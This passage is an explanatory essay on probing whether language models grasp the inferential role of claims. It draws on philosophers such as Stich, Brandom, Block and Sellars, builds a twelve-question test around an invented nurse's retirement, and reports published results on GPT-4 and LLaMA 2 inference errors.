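# Testing whether a language model understands what it says: inferential role and how to probe for it

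## What inferential role is, and why a correct sentence does not prove it

In an invented example, a speaker believes the sentence "Nurse Marta Olsen retired from the city hospital in March 2025." The speaker also accepts that Marta worked there before then and that her name should not be on the April 2025 rota, though the sentence states neither. A computer system could print the same sentence without accepting either. If a manager then had it draw up the April rota, it might put Marta down for a Tuesday night shift.

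A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may produce a correct sentence because it can work out what the sentence commits a speaker to, or because it has stored similar text. Philosophers argued about the same problem in humans for decades before these programs existed, and they introduced the term "inferential role". A claim's inferential role is its connections with other claims: what supports it, what follows from it, and what it rules out. For example, a letter that sets the start of Marta's pension at 1 April 2025 supports the claim that she retired from the hospital. It follows from this claim that she once worked there, and the claim rules out her never having had a job there. These connections differ in strength. Nobody can retire from a hospital without having worked for it, but the conclusion about the rota is a defeasible inference, a reasonable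 conclusion that further information can cancel, because some hospitals bring retired nurses back to cover odd shifts.

### Mrs. T and the parrot

A person can keep saying a true sentence after forgetting nearly everything that gave it meaning. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stephen Stich (1983) told the somewhat idealised story of Mrs. T, who had worked for his family when he was a child. In her youth she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In her sixties she would still recount it and explain its effects on the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory faded, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She first forgot recent events, then the difference between the Senate and the House, then who George Washington was.

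Some weeks before her death, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she replied that he was assassinated. But she could not say whether he was alive or dead. She did not know what an assassination was, whether an assassinated person dies, or what dying is, and she could not say whether she herself had died. When the conversation returned to McKinley, she again said that he was assassinated.

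Stich asked people whether Mrs. T believed that McKinley was assassinated, and almost everyone said no. He aimed the case at a theory on which a belief is a sentence stored in the head, and which belief it is depends on how the sentence would interact with other stored sentences, with perception and with behaviour. He pictured the sentences on a small screen in the brain, which the illness wiped until little more than "McKinley was assassinated" remained. If the old sentences about death and murder were restored, that sentence would combine with them just as it used to, so the theory implies that Mrs. T still believed it, contrary to common sense. Stich argued that when people judge what someone believes, they consider the other beliefs the person actually has, as well as how the sentence would interact with others if they were present. His eight-year-old son was a milder example. The boy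 could assert that E = mc², but he would need to learn much more physics for this to become a physicist's belief, even though the stored sentence itself would not change.

Stich's evidence here consists of intuitions, and he acknowledged that they shift with the framing of the question. He was unwilling to rest his case on them alone. Some of his examples also produced no clear verdict. He imagined future scientists with a very different theory of hydrogen who say that the Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. Most people's intuition was that these scientists both do and don't share our belief. So having a belief may come in degrees, with Mrs. T close to the bottom of the scale.

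Current language models can explain assassination at length, so they are not in her position with McKinley. A model is more likely to fail in a narrower way. It may have sound general knowledge of retirement and rotas but never connect a stored sentence about Marta to that knowledge.

Unlike Mrs. T, who lost the connections she once had, the parrot Robert Brandom describes in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the first chapter of his book *Articulating Reasons* (2000), never had any. Its trainer has taught it to say "That's red" in the presence of red things, and it may do so as reliably as any human observer. A thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees is reliable in the same way, and even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds, by rusting or not rusting. Brandom argues that the human observer differs in knowing how the claim relates to others. She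 knows that a red thing is coloured, that a scarlet thing is red, and that whatever is red all over is not green. The parrot does not treat "That's red" as following from or excluding anything. Brandom finds it easy and uninformative to say instead that the human is aware of the colour and the parrot is not. On his account, nobody can have just one concept, because having a concept consists partly in relating it to others.

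### Where the idea comes from

This line of thought draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Hammers and the word "um" have uses but no meaning, so his successors had to say which kind of use matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* credits the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars with first putting inference at the centre of the theory of meaning, in work from the 1950s. Gilbert Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, moved the emphasis from talk to thought, holding that a concept gets its content from its part in perception, reasoning and the planning of action. Ned Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, recommended a version of the idea to cognitive scientists and described the roles in causal terms. Harman and Block define role by the inferences a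 thinker makes or would make, whereas Brandom, who builds directly on Sellars, defines it by norms about which inferences a speaker ought to make.

Block's illustration is close to a specification for a machine. He proposed that a string of symbols stored in a system expresses the thought that if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal, if it affects the system in certain ways. When the system encounters "Felix is a cat", it tends to write "Felix is an animal". When it encounters "Felix is not an animal", it tends to write "Felix is not a cat" and to avoid writing "Felix is a cat". The question of whether Felix is an animal tends to make it search for "Felix is a cat".

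Most of the inferences that matter for ordinary claims are not valid by their logical form. "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" implies that Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh because of what "west" and "east" mean. Sellars called such steps material inferences. He rejected the common view that they are logical arguments with an unstated premise, such as "if it is raining, the streets will be wet" in the step from rain to wet streets. The step from Marta's retirement to the April rota is also a material inference, since it depends on what retiring is and what a rota is for. Brandom reproduces Sellars's list of possible positions on material inferences. The last, which Sellars did not hold, dismisses them as "activated associations which mimic inference", and someone who doubts that language models understand anything could describe a model's inferences in the same words.

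Brandom (2025) gives a more exact definition in the May lecture *Reasoning and Representing*, adapting an idea from the logicians Greg Restall and David Ripley. A set of claims implies a further claim if nobody could be entitled to accept the whole set and reject the further claim. A set is incompatible with a claim if nobody could be entitled to accept them together. A claim's content is its place in these relations of implication and incompatibility. By this definition, nobody could be entitled to accept the claim about Marta's retirement while denying that she ever worked at the hospital.

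The definition leaves open how to get out of such a position. On this question the lecture follows an argument of Harman's. If someone accepts one claim, and also accepts that a second follows from it, logic does not oblige her to accept the second. If she has excellent evidence against it, she should instead give up one of the beliefs she started with. A colleague who sees Marta work all of April on the ward under her old contract would do better to doubt the retirement claim than what she saw. A tester can therefore look for conflicts between a system's answers, but has to be careful in deciding which answer the system should have given up.

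All versions of the theory face the problem of which inferences count toward a word's meaning. If one person would infer that a tiger is dangerous and another would not, do they mean different things by "tiger"? What if they disagree about whether a tiger is an animal? Block saw no sharp line between the two cases and expected to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. Critics argue that if every inference counts, no two people ever mean the same thing by a word, because no two people have exactly the same beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that appealing to similarity does not obviously help, because to count the inferences two people share, we must already be able to tell when their concepts are the same.

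Testing a language model requires only the assumption that a speaker who understands a claim will usually draw its plainer consequences. Philosophers who explain meaning through reference or truth can accept this too, so a tester can leave open whether meaning consists in inferential role. Block himself says that any theory of meaning for psychology should explain why correct use of an expression is evidence that the user knows its meaning. The difficulty over tigers does affect which consequences to test. Someone can understand "retired" without having heard of hospitals bringing back retired nurses, but not while thinking that Marta can retire from a place where she never worked.

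### Recall and derivation

Developers make a language model in stages, and the first and usually the largest stage consists of predicting text. They collect a vast body of writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error, the loss, for a text of n tokens is

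L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token in view of those before it. Take the words "Marta Olsen retired from the city hospital in March", treat "2025" as a single token, and suppose (the figures are invented) that the model gives it a probability of 0.2. With natural logarithms, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

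The formula does not depend on how the model arrived at 0.9. The model may have used recall, which means producing an answer because the same or very similar text was in the training data. If a dozen websites had copied the sentence about Marta from a staff newsletter, the adjustments made in training could have linked its last word to its first ones. Or the model may have used derivation, which means working out an answer from other information. A model that had never been trained on the sentence could complete it from a pension letter dated February 2025 and a notice of Marta's farewell lunch in March, if both were in its prompt. It might write out its steps or give only the answer. Written steps do not prove derivation, since a model can also recall a worked solution.

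Training on prediction encourages a model both to store passages and to work out what comes next. Storing a passage is an effective way to predict it if it turns up often. But most of the passages in a large collection are not copies of others, and a model predicts those better if it can work out what is coming. For example, if a hospital memo lists the staff who left in March and then sets out the new rota, a model that drops the leavers' names from its predictions for the rota will have a lower loss than one that does not. Later training on example conversations and rewards for good answers also mostly scores the model's output, so it does not remove the ambiguity.

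Recall is not a defect in itself, since people often reason from premises they remember. Marta's old colleagues know that she has retired because they remember an email about it, and they can use that knowledge when they plan the April shifts. But a model can also recall the sentence without connecting it to anything else, and the sentence it prints is then identical. Suppose that a model that connects the claim properly prints it in 95 tries out of 100, and that a model that has only stored the string does so equally often (these figures are also invented). Seeing the sentence then gives no reason to think it came from the first model rather than the second. Asking for the April rota could tell them apart, provided that the answer to that request was not already in the training data.

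### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a system does on a given occasion. A fluent English speaker who garbles a sentence late at night still knows English. Judging competence from a single performance can lead us to underestimate or overestimate it. A model that leaves Marta on the rota may lack the connection between retiring and not working shifts, or it may have that connection but have lost track of one name among forty. A model that gets the retirement claim right may have the competence, or it may only have learned that string of words.

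Repeating the question does not help much with the second kind of doubt. Mrs. T could regularly give her answer about McKinley, but a hundred correct answers would have shown only that she had a stable habit. The gap in her understanding showed when someone asked her about related facts. A single failure on those facts should not settle the matter either, since people who understand what they are talking about also reason badly. Block asked whether conceptual role should depend on ideal reasoning or on how people actually reason, including mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, and he preferred not to answer. Whichever view one takes, it would be odd to require more consistency from a model than people achieve.

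Philosophers disagree about what a system must do to count as having a belief, but the distinction matters in practice however that debate is settled. A manager who asks whether Marta Olsen has retired usually needs the answer for other tasks, such as planning shifts, cancelling a door pass and deciding whom to call when somebody is sick. She will not ask the system about each of these separately and check the reply. A correct answer gives her some reason to rely on the system for the questions she has not asked if the claim has its usual connections in that system. If the answer came from a stored string, she can expect only the same sentence the next time she asks, and she should go through the rota herself.

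## Deciding what would count as having the belief

Suppose a hospital manager gives a language model the staff notices for March 2025, including one about Marta Olsen's retirement, and asks it for the April rota. The model leaves Marta out. Two philosophers could agree about every word of the exchange and still disagree about whether the model believes she has retired, because they disagree about what a belief is. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace many disputes about these systems to different assumptions about meaning and mental states. Researchers often leave these assumptions unstated, but use them to decide what to accept as evidence. A tester therefore has to choose a standard before the test so that she can't explain away any result afterwards.

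### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has a belief if crediting it with that belief is a good way to explain and predict what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a recent version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

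People already attribute beliefs to one another in this way, which supports the view. Marta's colleagues have never examined the manager's brain, but they know from her advertising Marta's post that she believes Marta has retired. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that an interpretationist need not require consciousness or even intelligence for belief, and can allow that very simple creatures have beliefs. This may be too generous, since a thermometer might then believe that the room is warm. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports Dennett's answer that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

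We can explain a thermometer's readings without saying it has beliefs. A language model is harder to explain this way, because nobody could predict the rota it writes by working through billions of parameters by hand. But the model could simply be reproducing text from its training data, which would also explain the rota without beliefs. An interpretationist should look for cases in which this explanation and the belief explanation predict different rotas.

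This view also ties beliefs to desires, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They cite Robert Stalnaker, for whom believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. If the manager wants a rota with deliberate mistakes for a training exercise, a model that believes Marta has retired might include her on purpose. So leaving her out is evidence of the belief only if the tester knows what the model is trying to do. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure whether chatbots behave stably enough for anyone to say what their goals are, and they find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's responses and used it to predict others. They report good predictions for the most capable models.

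Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly, in Millière and Buckner's summary, that chatbots have beliefs and intentions because they plainly answer questions, and answering only makes sense for a system with beliefs and intentions. Even if this argument works, it does not establish which beliefs a chatbot has. Mrs. T also answered the question about McKinley, and almost nobody concluded that she believed what she said.

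Dispositionalists such as Eric Schwitzgebel would look for more signs. On his account, to believe that Marta has retired is to be disposed to do, think and feel most of what we expect from someone who believes it. Such a person would take Marta off the rota, conclude that her post is vacant, and be surprised to meet her in uniform in May. Saying "Marta has retired" is only one of these dispositions, so the account handles well the case of people who sincerely say one thing and act on another. Someone may have only half of the dispositions, and then there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they believe it. This fits Stich's unclear cases better than a strict test would.

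If feelings such as surprise have to involve experience, a language model that plans every shift correctly might still have only part of the pattern. Narrow dispositionalists leave experience out of the pattern, and *AI Wellbeing* notes that their view, like interpretationism, implies that a range of artificial systems could have beliefs.

With either version, a tester needs to see the model in varied situations. Friedman and Duede (2026) explain why in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, using Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and merely accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on for some purpose. A planner who is unsure whether Marta's retirement has gone through may leave her off the rota to be safe, while payroll keeps her on its list, also to be safe. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across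 contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the stakes. So a tester can raise the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, then change the evidence while keeping the stakes fixed. Friedman and Duede doubt that current methods of reading a model's internal activity are fine-grained enough to tell the two states apart. Other philosophers, including Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, put internal states first. Herrmann and Levinstein count an internal state as belief-like only if it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model.

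### Belief as a commitment

Brandom's standard concerns a speaker's standing among other speakers. When a ward sister asserts that Marta has retired, she commits herself to that claim. Her colleagues may ask how she knows, and they may object if she then gives Marta a shift. Brandom describes them as keeping score of what each speaker is committed to and what she is entitled to say.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than the usual account, on which a word's meaning is the range of contexts in which it occurs. Brandom explains the norms of language before he explains the contents of minds, so they think we can apply his theory without first settling whether a model has intentions. They find a normative element in training with human feedback, in which people rank a model's responses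 and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. They acknowledge significant tensions between the theory and how models process language.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws the opposite conclusion from Brandom. In an exchange with a language model, only the person receiving the output enforces correctness, only humans are accountable, and an output counts as whatever people take it to be. A more capable model would not change this, because on Fenoglio's account undertaking a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. Behavioural evidence cannot show that a system holds such a position, just as skill at medicine cannot show that someone has a licence to practise. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

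Feedback training gives Arai and Tsugawa less support than they need. A rater who prefers the rota without Marta changes how the model later responds, just as a trainer changes how Brandom's parrot responds, but neither holds the trainee to what it said last week. Under Fenoglio's criterion, however, nothing a test could measure would bear on the question. A tester can measure whether a model keeps track of the commitments a person would take on by asserting the sentence. If it puts Marta down for the Tuesday night shift, it has lost track of them, and the manager who pinned up the rota has to answer for the mistake.

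### The case against belief and meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what the object is and takes her to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, even though her hearers had good reason to understand the word differently.

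The same reasoning applies to the sentence "Marta told Ingrid that she was retiring." A colleague who says this has one of the two women in mind. If a model prints it without any intention, there is no fact about which of them "she" refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to words that seem unambiguous. Any sound or mark could have had another meaning, and they think a speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain.

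Their claim that models lack these intentions is the weaker part of the argument. It rests partly on models being trained only on text, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some models also process images. An interpretationist would also reject the claim, because by that standard a model intends to talk about Ingrid if crediting it with that intention predicts the rest of what it writes about her. In a case of this kind from Lederman and Mahowald, models appear to coin names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters, and it is hard to see how such names could have inherited their reference from the training data. So whether models can have intentions depends on the standard for mental states, which is the matter in dispute.

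The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is also sceptical. In a passage quoted by Arai and Tsugawa, he writes that a model "has no notion of truth or falsehood" because it lacks the means to use these concepts as people do. But he accepts that the word "belief" fits better when a model is part of a larger system that can check the model's statements against the world. A rota system that could check whether Marta's door pass was still in use would be a small step towards this.

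People who deny that models believe or mean anything still have a use for the tests. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves think that readers can gain knowledge from meaningless outputs, and those readers need to know which outputs to trust. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes between crediting a model with inferential semantics and crediting it with referential semantics. A skeptic could therefore accept that a model connects "retired" with "not on the rota" in the right way, but doubt that its word "Marta" refers to anybody. Questions about what follows from a claim provide evidence about those connections, but not about reference.

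### Could behaviour ever be enough?

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversational test. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would say that Marta should not be on the April rota and give a sensible answer to every follow-up question. But it only looks up its replies, and the only intelligence involved is its programmers'. If Block is right, no pattern of answers guarantees understanding, and an interpretationist who looks only at the answers will credit the machine with beliefs it lacks.

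The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester says only 200 words, with five sensible choices for each. She could then say 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, different things, and the machine needs an entry for each. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that does well in open conversation must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations. Block knew about this problem and claimed only that the machine is logically possible. He thought this was enough to show that intelligence and intelligent behaviour differ.

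Both sides can be right, since Block's point is about what "intelligence" means and the reply is about how to explain a system that exists, which is what interests a tester. Millière and Buckner report that language models memorise some passages word for word, but can store only a limited amount this way, and that they also produce text that isn't in their training data. The models are therefore not lookup tables like Block's machine.

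The reply from size rules out a lookup table for all conversations, but any current model could easily store thirty obvious questions about a celebrity's retirement, with their answers. Behaviour is good evidence against lookup only if the tester draws her questions from far more possibilities than the model could have stored. Using an invented nurse helps, because no website mentions her. The tester still has to decide which of the countless possible questions about Marta bear on the belief that she has retired.

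### Which inferences belong to the belief

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that defenders of inferential role have no principled way to decide which inferences fix the content of a belief. The obvious proposal is to count inferences that hold because of what words mean and exclude those that hold because of how the world happens to be. But W. V. Quine had attacked this distinction, and many defenders of inferential role accept his attack. Without the distinction, any reason for counting some inferences seems to be a reason for counting all of them.

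Philosophers call this result holism. It keeps two people from meaning the same thing by a word. If one nurse thinks that retired staff keep their parking permits and another does not, they cannot properly disagree about whether Marta has retired, because each has a different claim in mind. A speaker would also lose her old belief whenever she learned a new fact. A tester who corrected a model about parking permits would have to throw out the previous day's results, because they concerned a different belief. Fodor and Lepore concluded that meaning is not inferential role.

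The objection to Block's appeal to similarity of meaning matters less to a tester, because she does not have to compare contents in two minds. She writes dependent questions, whose answers the claim settles or makes likely but does not state, and compares a model's replies with those of competent speakers. She can ask every model the same question by using the same wording, and she can count matching replies without a theory of when two concepts are identical.

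Counting correct answers alone can be misleading, though. In an invented example, two models answer twenty questions about Marta. The first gets eighteen right, but denies that Marta ever worked at the hospital and expects her on the ward every day in April. The second gets those two right but misses six questions about pensions and farewell parties, so it scores fourteen. Most people would say the second model has more of the belief despite its lower score, so some inferences have to count for more than others.

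A tester can decide which inferences are central by what the model will be used for, although this reply also seems open to Quine's attack, since calling an inference "central" appears to redraw the missing line. A hospital that wants help with rotas has a reason to treat availability for shifts as central, and a pension office has a reason to treat the retirement date that way. A verdict therefore holds only relative to a list of central inferences. Two testers with different lists may reach different verdicts about the same model without either being mistaken, so they should publish their lists. Whatever the purpose, the list should probably include the inference that Marta once worked at the hospital.

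### From a stored sentence to a general procedure

Once the tester has a list, she still needs to know what sort of process produced the answers. Such processes range from recall to derivation, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines three points along that range. Memorisation is the capacity to reproduce a sequence of tokens almost exactly, and it usually fails if the wording changes more than slightly. Comprehension, as the paper uses the term, consists of learned associations between tokens that survive paraphrase and small changes. Reasoning is a search through intermediate concepts for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer. The result of each step determines which step the system takes next and when it stops.

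Three questions from standard tests illustrate the definitions. The first requires naming the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. Nobody could work out the label "appeal to ignorance" from the question, so a correct answer depends on having stored it. In the second, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and a simple association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the answer. The third describes a study in which a special programme for children aged three to five improved their chances at school, followed by a flawed argument that a similar programme would help all children. To find the flaw, a system has to interpret the argument and try out several possible objections.

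"Comprehension" is a strong word for the middle of the range, where a system may have only shallow rules. Suppose a model leaves people off the rota whenever their names appear near the word "retired". It would handle Marta correctly in many wordings, but it would also drop Jonas Berg, whose notice reads "Jonas Berg has not retired", and a nurse whose husband has retired. Its developers could patch the rule for both cases. After enough patches, its rotas would be hard to distinguish from those of a model with a general procedure for working out who left which employer on what date and comparing this with the dates of the rota.

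Experiments with the board game Othello show how hard it can be to place a real model on the range. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Every game begins with one of four moves. Goldstein and Levinstein recount that when the researchers left all games with one of these openings out of the training data, the model played just as well in those games. Its success on new games rules out simple recall, but doesn't establish that it uses a general procedure. Later work, reported by Millière and Buckner, suggests that the model relies on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, with no single consistent method for working out the state of the board.

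A model's place on the range can also change during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. At first the model solved every problem in its training data but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and did well on both. It then lost the part that had stored the answers.

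Whether a question tests reasoning depends on the model's training data, so nobody can tell from the wording alone. In an example from Nwadike and colleagues, a model trained on three school math problems of a certain kind may have to reason its way through a fourth. After training on 10,000 of them, it can solve the next by following a familiar pattern, and if the test problem itself was in the training data, it can recall the answer.

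Their definition of reasoning is too demanding for the retirement claim. An experienced planner who hears that Marta has retired leaves her off the April rota in one step, without any search. She has still derived the conclusion, because she could do the same for a nurse she had never heard of. A distinction by Nicholas Shea, which Millière and Buckner discuss, fits her case better. He distinguishes computations that depend on the particular content, such as completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", from those that work the same way whatever the content, such as inferring "q" from "if p, then q" and "p". The planner's inference lies somewhere between the two, because it depends on what "retired" means but should not depend on the nurse's name or the month. Small differences are acceptable, because people also reason less well when the subject matter conflicts with the logic.

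### A target for the retirement claim

A tester can now write down what she is looking for without deciding whether to call it a belief. The model has the retirement claim either in its prompt or from its training, and neither of them contains the answers to her questions. It meets the target if it does the following reliably:

- It treats it as settled that Marta worked at the city hospital before she retired.
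- It leaves her off the April 2025 rota unless it has a reason to include her, and it puts her back when it learns that the hospital has hired her for odd shifts.
- It uses the claim in tasks that do not mention retirement, such as deciding whom to call when somebody is sick.
- It gives matching answers when she changes the wording, or puts another name, employer and date in place of Marta's.

The clearest evidence that a model does not meet this target would be that it repeats the claim correctly and produces sound rotas for other staff, but keeps giving Marta ordinary shifts in April. Losing the sentence or being unable to plan a rota could not then explain the failure. A model also fails if its correct answers disappear when the names change, which would suggest recall, or if it still leaves Marta off the rota after the hospital has rehired her. The tester should also run the same task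 without the retirement notice. If the model leaves Marta off just as often, the claim did not affect its answer.

One mistake in a rota of forty names would not refute the statement, and neither would ignorance of the hospital's pension rules. The tester should decide how many failures are too many before she sees the answers.

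## Writing questions that test what follows from a claim

A tester needs dependent questions with known answers before she can count a model's failures. She can write them by taking the retirement claim, "Marta Olsen retired from the city hospital in March 2025", and going through each kind of connection it has with other claims.

### Twelve questions about Marta

Entailments are the easiest to find. The tester looks for statements that must be true if Marta retired, such as that she left her post at the hospital.

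To find a presupposition, the tester negates the claim and checks what a reader would still assume. Someone who reads "Marta Olsen did not retire from the city hospital in March 2025" will still assume that she had worked there, but has no reason to think that she left. The original claim therefore presupposes that she had worked there, but not that she left. Negation does not always preserve a presupposition, since a colleague could add "she never worked here in the first place".

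For defeasible inferences, the tester asks what a sensible colleague would assume until told otherwise. For example, Marta probably draws a pension from the hospital, but she may have chosen to put it off. The question should include the word "probably", because without it a careful model could fairly reply that it can't tell.

An incompatible claim is one that cannot be true if the retirement claim is true. A model could detect the contradiction in "Marta Olsen did not retire from the city hospital" just by matching the words. "Marta has never had a job" makes a better question because the model has to connect retiring with having had a job.

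Questions about grounds require the model to reason from evidence to the claim, so the tester withholds the notice. The letter about Marta's pension is one example. An advert for her old post supports the claim that she left, but the hospital would also have placed one if it had dismissed her.

For practical consequences, the tester sets a task, such as drafting the April rota, and checks what the model did about Marta.

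The tester also needs tempting non-consequences, which are often true of people who retire but do not follow from the claim. Marta could be 65 or 58, but a model biased towards familiar conclusions may pick the usual age. A model might also conclude that the hospital dismissed her, since people lose their posts that way too. "Did the hospital dismiss Marta?" is a bad question, though, because competent speakers may answer it differently. Some would say no, because retiring is different from losing your job, and others would say that they can't tell, because employers sometimes let people retire to spare them a dismissal. The tester can avoid the problem by asking whether the advert for Marta's post shows that she retired rather than being dismissed, because the answer is no whichever group is right.

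With two questions for each of six topics, the set looks like this:

| No. | What it tests | What the model reads | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entailment | The retirement claim | Did Marta leave her post at the hospital? | Yes |
| 2 | The same inference, reversed | "Marta Olsen left her post at the city hospital in March 2025" | Did she retire? | Can't tell |
| 3 | Presupposition | "Marta Olsen did not retire from the city hospital in March 2025" | Had she worked there? | Yes |
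| 4 | Incompatibility | The retirement claim | Could it also be true that she has never had a job? | No |
| 5 | Defeasible inference | The retirement claim | Is she probably drawing her hospital pension in May 2025? | Yes |
| 6 | The same inference, cancelled | The claim, and "She has put off her hospital pension until 2027" | Is she probably drawing her hospital pension in May 2025? | No |
| 7 | Grounds | "Marta Olsen's hospital pension starts on 1 April 2025" | Does this support the claim that she retired in March? | Yes |
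| 8 | Insufficient grounds | "The hospital advertised Marta Olsen's post in March 2025" | Does this show that she retired, rather than that the hospital dismissed her? | No |
| 9 | Practical consequence | The retirement claim | Should the April 2025 rota give her ordinary shifts? | No |
| 10 | The same kind of consequence, cancelled | The claim, and "She came back to work there in June 2025" | Can the July 2025 rota give her shifts? | Yes |
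| 11 | Tempting non-consequence | The retirement claim | Was she 65 when she retired? | Can't tell |
| 12 | The same question, settled | The claim, and "She retired on her 65th birthday" | Was she 65 when she retired? | Yes |

None of these questions requires the model to define "retire". A tester who wants to measure the model's Potemkin rate also has to ask for a definition, because the rate is the share of questions about using a concept that the model gets wrong after defining it correctly.

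The tester's own answers may be wrong or open to argument, so other people should take the test before any model does. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, wrote much simpler questions than these and still had three people label 100 examples of each of 11 types. The majority gave the expected answer 97.55% of the time, and all three agreed on 91% of the examples. If three nurses disagree about question 8, the tester should reword it or drop it.

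### Why every question has a partner

Retiring from a post implies leaving it, but leaving does not imply retiring, since Marta could have resigned, moved to another hospital or lost her job. If a model has only learned that "retired" and "left" tend to occur together, it will answer question 1 correctly but wrongly say yes to question 2. The tester can reverse the inference only by negating both claims. If Marta did not leave her post, she did not retire from it.

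Partner questions also show when a model favours one answer. In the table, the two questions in each pair have different right answers, so a program that always printed "yes" would get six of the 12 questions right but never both in a pair.

Basmov and colleagues found a bias of this kind in real models. They gave a model two texts and asked whether the second was true, false or neutral in view of the first. Some pairs replaced a noun with "someone" or "something". Others moved from a specific description to a general one or the reverse, as questions 1 and 2 do, and others dropped an adverb of uncertainty such as "allegedly". They then placed the first text inside a longer sentence. The original inference still holds after a factive expression such as "We are happy that", which presupposes that what follows is true, but not after a non-factive expression such as "I hope" or "I think".

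The table below gives a shortened example of each kind, with the percentage of cases in which people or models answered that the second text follows. GPT-4 is the June 2023 version, and LLaMA 2 is the 70-billion-parameter chat model, the largest in its series.

| First text → second text | Does it follow? | People | GPT-4 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The princess has given birth" → "Someone has given birth" | Yes | 100 | 100 | 31 |
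| "I hope the princess has given birth" → "Someone has given birth" | No | 0 | 97 | 30 |
| "She planted blue and purple pansies" → "She planted pansies" | Yes | 89 | 70 | 36 |
| "I think she planted blue and purple pansies" → "She planted pansies" | No | 1 | 44 | 34 |
| "Susan made a dress" → "Susan made a long dress" | No | 5 | 33 | 46 |
| "They were allegedly living in the home" → "They were living in the home" | No | 0 | 61 | 90 |

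GPT-4 was right every time on the plain sentences about someone giving birth. With "I hope" or a similar phrase in front, it was right only 3% of the time, so its average over the two groups was 51.5%. A program that always answered "it follows" would have scored 50%. GPT-4 did better on the sentences about pansies, where adding "I think" made it much less likely to accept the conclusion, though it was still far more likely to accept it than people were.

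LLaMA 2 shows how a model can seem to improve without changing its behaviour. On plain sentences of the first kind, it chose "neutral" 61% of the time, when it should have said that the conclusion followed. After non-factive phrases, it chose "neutral" 65% of the time, and this was now the right answer. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 65%, although its mix of answers was almost the same. Basmov and colleagues judged that it was probably right for the wrong reason. They could see this because each kind of question had a single right answer and they reported the results for each kind separately.

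Asking the tested version of ChatGPT to write out its reasoning did not solve the problem. Without written reasoning, it was more inclined to accept a conclusion after either kind of phrase. With written reasoning, it became less inclined to accept one after either kind, so it still failed to distinguish "We are happy that" from "I hope". In a sample of its explanations, 23.6% combined wrong reasoning with a correct answer.

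Companies replaced all these models long ago, so the figures are out of date. The design is still useful, and so is the warning against testing only one side of an inference.

### Premises that cancel a conclusion

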